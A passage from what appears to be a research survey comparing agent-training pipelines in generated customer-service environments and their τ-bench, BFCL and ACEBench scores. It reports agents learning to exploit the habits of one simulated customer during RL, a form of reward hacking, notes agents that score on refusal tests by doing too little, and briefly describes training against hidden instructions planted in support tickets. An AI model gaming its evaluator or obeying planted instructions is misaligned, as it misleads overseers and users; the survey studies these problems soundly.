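| CodeGym | Qwen2.5-32B | 41.4 → 54.4 | 26.8 → 31.2 | 8.7 |
| AgentScaler | Qwen3-8B | 45.2 → 50.4 | 25.0 → 42.0 | 11.1 |
| AgentScaler | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 67.8 → 70.4 | 48.0 → 54.0 | 4.3 |
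| AutoForge | Qwen3-30B-A3B | 67.8 → 73.1 | 48.0 → 56.5 | 6.9 |
| EnvScaler | Qwen3-8B | 46.4 → 53.6 | 30.0 → 36.0 | 6.6 |

The comparison is rough because the base models differ and a weak model has more room to improve. Still, an agent can gain 5 to 10 points on τ-bench without any practice in following a business's rules. CodeGym's agent also improved far more in retail, where common sense helps a lot, than in the airline domain. In every other row except EnvScaler's, the larger gain was in the airline domain, which may mean that practice in businesses teaches something that puzzles don't.

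The CodeGym agents seem to have learned persistence and planning. During training they made more and more tool calls per task, approaching the number a correct solution needs. In one ALFWorld household task, the untrained 32-billion-parameter model went straight to the fridge to look for a tomato. The trained model also went to the fridge, but first wrote a plan for finding, heating and throwing away the tomato. The model's success rate on ALFWorld rose from 66.8% to 80.8% after training.

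General skill of this kind can't explain all of LOGIGEN's improvement. On τ²-bench, the same CodeGym agent rose only from 24.7% to 30.7%, and a 14-billion-parameter version fell by one point. The rest of LOGIGEN's much larger gain could come from practicing with policy documents, but it could also come from practicing with customers, training in familiar domains or imitating a stronger model.

Du and colleagues also compared RL with two kinds of SFT, each on 10,000 examples:

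| Training of Qwen2.5-32B | New CodeGym environments | Average of outside tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.1% | 42.3% |
| SFT on solutions by a program | 65.6% | 41.3% |
| SFT on solutions by a stronger model | 75.0% | 47.9% |
| RL | 81.0% | 49.6% |

Training the model to imitate a program taught it the CodeGym tasks but didn't improve its scores on outside benchmarks. Those scores rose almost as much as with RL when the model imitated a language model instead. Arunkumar and colleagues found something similar with explanations of policy decisions.

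### New tools and new formats

ACEBench mainly tests whether an agent writes the right tool calls, and it requires them in its own notation. Fang and colleagues count it as both a new domain and a new format, because none of their training tools appear in it. Overall scores rose from 49.5% to 65.9% for their 4-billion-parameter agent, from 65.9% to 67.4% for the 8-billion one, and from 67.2% to 75.7% for the 30-billion one. All three also improved on the Chinese version, as did AutoForge's agent, even though it was trained only on English data.

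Song and colleagues altered ACEBench to accept the usual tool format, so only the domain was new to the agents. EnvScaler's 8-billion-parameter agent rose from 60.0% to 72.5% on ACEBench's agent tasks. Across three model sizes, SFT in EnvScaler's environments added an average of 11.6 points on these tasks and 8.7 on BFCL's multi-turn tasks, but only 4.3 on τ-bench. Song and colleagues attribute the small gain on τ-bench to its complicated rules. In τ-bench's airline domain, the score of their 1.7-billion-parameter agent, the smallest, fell from 16% to 14%.

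The gains don't always carry over to other service businesses. VitaBench tests agents on food delivery, local shops and travel booking, and its tasks require longer reasoning than τ-bench's. When Cai and colleagues tested AgentScaler's 30B-A3B agent on it, the agent did worse than its base model in all four parts of the benchmark. In food delivery, for example, the success rate fell from 35% before training to 25% after. AutoForge's agent, which started from the same model, reached 46%.

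Agent World Model's 8-billion-parameter agent improved on both tests that don't involve customers. Its overall BFCL score rose from 53.8% to 65.9%, and its score on MCP-Universe, which uses real services such as maps and financial data, rose from 6.7% to 11.2%. The agent improved mostly on easy tasks. When Wang and colleagues sorted the BFCL tasks by the number of tool calls they need, the agent had gained 26.7 points on the simplest group but only 1.1 on the hardest. On τ²-bench, the corresponding gains were 9.3 and 4.5 points.

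### Knowing when not to act

The six papers' main results don't include separate scores for τ-bench tasks in which the agent should refuse. Three parts of other benchmarks come closest, and agents improved little on them or got worse:

| Test | Agent | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL: making no call when no tool fits | Agent World Model, 8B | 76.4% | 70.8% |
| ACEBench: handling incomplete or faulty requests | AgentScaler, 4B | 84.7% | 76.7% |
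| ACEBench: handling incomplete or faulty requests | AgentScaler, 30B-A3B | 86.7% | 82.7% |
| BFCL: noticing that a necessary tool is missing | EnvScaler, 8B, SFT only | 33.5% | 33.0% |

Not all scores fell. AgentScaler's 8-billion-parameter agent improved slightly on the faulty requests, from 75.3% to 76.7%, and Agent World Model's other two agents hardly changed on the first test. RL also raised EnvScaler's score in the last row to 36.0%.

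The training tasks may explain this. Agent World Model has no tasks that call for a refusal, and Wang and colleagues think its reward for correctly formatted tool calls also discouraged the agent from declining to make one. Song and colleagues point out that EnvScaler's training tasks had no missing tools. EnvScaler did, however, include conversations in which the agent had to ask the customer for details. SFT on these conversations raised the score on BFCL tasks with missing details from 22.0% to 30.5%, while SFT on tasks that gave all the details at the start raised it only to 23.5%.

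An agent can also score well on such tests by doing too little, so a refusal score means little without a score for requests that the agent should carry out. In Wang and colleagues' retest, EnvScaler's 8-billion-parameter agent correctly made no call in 90.3% of the cases where no tool fitted, up from 76.4%, but its score on one group of ordinary BFCL tasks fell from 59.6% to 33.7%.

Even these tests don't involve a policy document. In all of them, a tool or a piece of information is missing or wrong. When the kitchen shop's customer asks for a refund on day 41, the agent has a working refund tool and every detail it needs, and the policy document is its only reason to refuse.

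### Different baselines and different customers

A reported gain also depends on how well the untrained model copes with the test. Song and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both measured EnvScaler's agents on BFCL's multi-turn tasks:

| Model | Song and colleagues | Wang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 25.4 → 38.0 | 39.4 → 37.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 28.9 → 41.9 | 43.9 → 45.0 |

The two papers report nearly the same scores for the trained agents, but their scores for the untrained ones differ by 14 to 15 points. One difference between the setups is that Wang and colleagues had the agents call every tool through two general-purpose ones. If Song and colleagues' setup suited the untrained models badly, a large part of the 13-point gain may come from the models getting used to it. But in Szot and colleagues' comparison, the larger model gained almost 11 points, so Wang and colleagues'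 setup could be the unusual one.

Scores also depend on which model plays the customer. Cai and colleagues normally used GPT-4.1 for this role in τ²-bench. When they replaced it with GPT-5 in its thinking mode, AutoForge's telecom score rose from 76.3% to 90.4% with no change to the agent. The retail and airline scores rose by only 1.5 points each. Customers in the telecom domain have to use tools themselves, so a weak simulator can easily make a task fail. LOGIGEN's telecom score of 88.6% comes from a test with DeepSeek-V3.2 as the customer, so it doesn't show that LOGIGEN's agent is better than AutoForge's in this domain.

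LOGIGEN also used DeepSeek-V3.2 as the customer during training, and an agent can learn to exploit the habits of one simulator. Zeng and colleagues demonstrated this by training two copies of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model with RL, one with highly predictable replies from the simulator and the other with more varied replies. The copy trained on predictable replies earned higher rewards in training, but when GPT-4.1 played the customers, its retail score peaked after 600 to 700 training steps and then fell sharply. Its score stayed high when DeepSeek-V3.2 played the customers, so testing only with the simulator used in training would have hidden the problem.

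The copy with varied customers still performed well with GPT-4.1, and Zeng and colleagues used this setting for their main agents. But their main results come only from tests with DeepSeek-V3.2, so some of the 79.5% may depend on the agent having encountered that customer before.

### Where the strongest models stand

These pipelines mostly improve small models, and the strongest general models score higher without any published training on generated businesses. LLM Stats' *Tau2 Telecom* lists Claude Opus 4.6 first, at 99.3%. AnotherWrapper's *tau-bench Retail* also lists it first, at 91.9% as of August 2026. In the airline domain, GPT-5.1 had the highest score in OpenRouter's tests in November 2026, at 80.0%. OpenRouter passes requests on to many companies' models and runs the benchmark to compare the companies that host them, not to find the best model, so stronger models may score higher.

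LOGIGEN's larger agent scores about 7 points below these scores in retail, 11 in telecom and 15 in the airline domain. Its results are still impressive for a 32-billion-parameter model, which a company could run on its own hardware. The gap is widest in the airline domain, where the policy document matters most, but all three gaps are approximate because the evaluations used different simulators.

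Telecom scores this close to 100% leave no room to tell the best models apart. A successor benchmark, τ³-bench, is harder. In June 2026, LLM Stats' *TAU3-Bench* listed only four models, with Xiaomi's MiMo-V2.5-Pro scoring highest at 72.9%. None of the six papers tested its agents on τ³-bench.

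## What have model developers disclosed about training this way?

Some companies have released models trained in generated environments. Four reports describe this training in detail: Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the Meituan LongCat Team's *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (2026) and NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026). DeepSeek and Meituan show that it raised scores on outside benchmarks. Only NVIDIA describes generating written customer-service policies, and it doesn't separate their effect from that of its other training data.

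| Model | What the developer generated | Tool replies come from | Judge of success | Written policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | Over 20,000 tools, thousands of agents | A simulator | Language model with a rubric | Not mentioned |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1,827 environments, 4,417 tasks | Code | Code | Not mentioned |
| LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 | Over 10,000 environments in more than 20 domains | Code | Rubric | Not mentioned |
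| Nemotron 3 Super | 279,116 conversations in 838 domains | Language model | Language model | Generated |

"Not mentioned" means only that the description of the environments doesn't bring up policies. The developer may still have used them.

The counts also measure different things. Each LongCat environment holds one task, and the pipeline draws its tools from shared collections of more than 60, so the 10,000 environments may be closer to 10,000 tasks in a few dozen large businesses than to 10,000 separate businesses.

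### How developers build the environments

Moonshot began by collecting more than 3,000 real tools from GitHub and generating the rest by dividing broad categories, such as financial trading, into narrower applications. The announcement on the Kimi website mentions hundreds of domains and hundreds of agents, but the technical report describes thousands of agents.

The pipeline makes each agent by combining a set of tools with a generated system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation. Some of these prompts may have contained business rules, since a company would normally put its policy document there, but the report doesn't confirm this. Simulated users then talk to the agent, while the tool simulator tracks changes and sometimes returns a partial failure. A judge model compares each conversation with a rubric that lists the success criteria and expected tool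 use. Kimi K2 learned from the successful conversations through SFT.

DeepSeek used RL in coded environments instead. An agent receives a type of task, such as planning a trip, then collects data from the internet, stores it in a database and writes tools to search it. It also writes a simple task with a solution program and a verifier, then makes the task harder step by step. The solution program can't read the database directly, so an agent with the same tools should be able to solve the task too. DeepSeek kept only the environments in which its model succeeded at least once in 100 attempts. This removed impossible tasks, but probably also some that were just very hard.

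In one example, a user wants a three-day trip from Hangzhou with a budget that depends on the price of the second night's hotel. If the hotel costs 800 yuan or more, that day's two restaurants must cost less than 350 yuan in total and have at least four stars each. If it costs between 500 and 800 yuan, only one restaurant needs four stars. These conditions resemble a policy, but they come from the user, so an agent that follows them is doing what the user wants, whereas the kitchen shop's agent had to apply a rule that went against the customer's request.

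DeepSeek's report also mentions 85,000 prompts, but only about 5% of them belong to the generated environments. Most of the others are search and coding tasks that use real tools.

Meituan's pipeline writes the tools and database code for a domain, then samples a chain of tools that work together. It adds the records that the chain needs and writes a task, a user profile and a rubric. It makes the environment harder by adding more tools, but only those whose requirements the existing records meet. Otherwise, missing or inconsistent records could make a correct solution fail, and training would penalize the agent for it. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, describes a similar method that starts with only the name of a domain. Because each task follows a path through existing tools, it can't require a tool that doesn't exist.

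### Evidence of transfer

To test its generated environments separately, DeepSeek took the model after SFT and trained it by RL on the generated tasks alone, with reasoning mode switched off. Scores rose substantially on three tests of tool use, τ²-bench, MCP-Universe and MCP-Mark. The report plots these gains but doesn't give the numbers. DeepSeek had trained an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, by RL only in search and coding environments, which didn't improve its scores on the same benchmarks.

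This suggests that the kind of environment matters as well as the amount of RL, although the two models may have differed in other ways. It doesn't show that the model learned to read policies. If the generated environments had no policy documents, the gain on τ²-bench must have come from something else, such as better planning or tool use.

DeepSeek's finished model scored 81.1% on τ²-bench's retail tasks, 96.2% on telecom and 63.8% on airline. LOGIGEN's agents learned by imitating this model, so some of their improvement may come indirectly from DeepSeek's environments rather than from LOGIGEN's own policy documents.

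Meituan reports that scores on several agent benchmarks rose during RL on generated data alone. It also built a test called Random Complex Tasks, which generates 100 new tasks for each run. LongCat solved 35.8% of them, compared with 32.6% for Claude Opus 4.5 and 32.5% for both Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.2. The test's generator is modeled on the pipeline that produced LongCat's training environments, so LongCat's small lead could come from familiarity with that style of task.

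*Micius-Flash* (2026) describes environments based on expert-reviewed semiconductor work. To test the pipeline behind them more widely, the developers used it to generate training data for game development, then tested the results on other game development tasks. This shows that the method isn't limited to semiconductors, but it doesn't show that practice with semiconductors helps an agent make games.

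### Training with unreliable users and tools

*LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* includes a comparison close to domain randomization. Meituan trained the model by RL with and without two kinds of noise: users who write ambiguously or behave unpredictably, and tools that fail or return incomplete results. The noise started mild and increased as the model learned to handle it. Meituan made the noisy versions of the benchmarks with its own noise generator.

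| Test | Before RL | RL without noise | RL with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench | 78.8% | 87.1% | 88.2% |
| τ²-bench with noise | 58.8% | 62.2% | 67.1% |
| VitaBench | 10.0% | 28.6% | 29.3% |
| VitaBench with noise | 6.3% | 13.3% | 20.5% |

RL without noise raised the ordinary τ²-bench score by 8.3 points but the noisy score by only 3.4. Adding noise to training raised the noisy score by another 4.9 points without lowering the ordinary one. The starting model had already been trained on generated conversations in 33 domains, so the first column doesn't show how the model would perform without generated data.

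The result agrees with AgentRobustBench and has the same limit. The noise doesn't change the rules, so an agent that had memorized them could handle it just as well.

### NVIDIA's generated policies

The pipeline in *Nemotron 3 Super* comes closest to generating many businesses with rules of their own. It has six steps:

1. A language model proposes domains and divides them into more specialized ones.
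2. Models write customer-service policies and related tools, then revise them. A judge model filters out poor ones.
3. For each policy, a model invents customers with a background and a request.
4. Models play the agent, the customer and the environment in 16 conversations for each pair of policy and customer.
5. A judge model examines both the outcome and the steps that led to it.
6. The successful conversations become examples for SFT, unless all 16 attempts succeeded or all 16 failed.

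Training for the previous model, Nemotron 3 Nano, used only 15,588 conversations from five domains. The description doesn't specify how many different policies the 838 domains contain or how much their rules differ. It also doesn't mention changing the rules of an existing business.

The last step probably favors customers whose cases require reading the policy, because it drops easy ones such as a refund on day 10. But if a rule were so unusual that every attempt broke it, the pipeline would drop that customer too, and the model would get no example of the rule it most needed to practice. The model could also learn to imitate any violation the judge missed.

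NVIDIA then applied a form of RL described in *PivotRL* (2026). It takes single turns from the example conversations and keeps those where the model's attempts vary in quality and tend to fall short of the example. The model is rewarded for an action similar to the one in the example. This takes less compute than simulating whole conversations, but the reward depends on the example being right. If the agent in the example misread the refund window, the model would be rewarded for making the same mistake.

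NVIDIA compared the finished model with two others of similar size on τ²-bench:

| Model | Retail | Airline | Telecom | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Super | 62.8% | 56.3% | 64.4% | 61.2% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 67.8% | 49.2% | 66.0% | 61.0% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 62.6% | 66.0% | 95.0% | 74.5% |

Nemotron 3 Super beat GPT-OSS-120B by 7 points in the airline domain but trailed Qwen3.5-122B by almost 10. The three models differ in far more than their practice with policies, so little can be concluded from their scores about how much the generated policies helped. Still, the scores show that training on many such conversations doesn't guarantee a high score. LOGIGEN's 32-billion-parameter agent averaged 79.5%, but it specialized in this kind of task and was tested with a different simulated customer.

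NVIDIA found that variety across skills matters. It used 21 RL environments, counting whole types of training, such as mathematics and coding, as environments. Training on all of them at once gave stable gains, while training on only one severely lowered scores on other benchmarks. Liu, Guan and colleagues saw similar losses when they trained agents in one environment at a time.

According to NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), adding environments gives each domain a smaller share of every training batch, so the model learns less about it at each step. NVIDIA therefore trained more than ten specialized teacher models. The main model makes its own attempts in every domain, and the teacher for that domain scores each token.

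One teacher model specializes in conversations that involve tool use. NVIDIA added training tasks whose steps depend on one another, to discourage agents from ending a conversation too early. Szot and colleagues had suspected a similar weakness in NVIDIA's Nemotron-Agentic data.

Another teacher is trained to ignore instructions from the wrong source. For example, an agent might look up a support ticket that contains a hidden instruction to change a record. Obeying it requires a tool that the user's request doesn't need, so a program can check the tool calls to determine whether the agent obeyed. This training could help agents resist the kind of official-sounding requests that misled agents in *HANDBOOK.md*.

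### What developers have released

Outsiders can check little of this directly. In January 2026, Lyu and colleagues complained that the developers of Qwen3, LongCat, Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3.2 and MiniMax M2 had released neither their synthetic data nor detailed descriptions of how they made it. Wang and colleagues make the same point in the Agent World Model paper about the environments of DeepSeek and Alibaba's Tongyi Lab. Meituan's January 2026 report does describe its pipeline in some detail, and the company promised to release its noise generator. NVIDIA has published most of its RL environments.

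Newer reports describe more quality checks. In *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), several agents attempt each generated coding task, and another agent looks for faults in the environment, mismatches between the task and its scoring, and ways to cheat. DeepSeek also turns failures reported by its employees into new environments, so some environments are based on real work. But without access to the environments, other researchers can't count how often a rule repeats, look for overlap with τ²-bench's policy documents, or check whether the answer keys are right.
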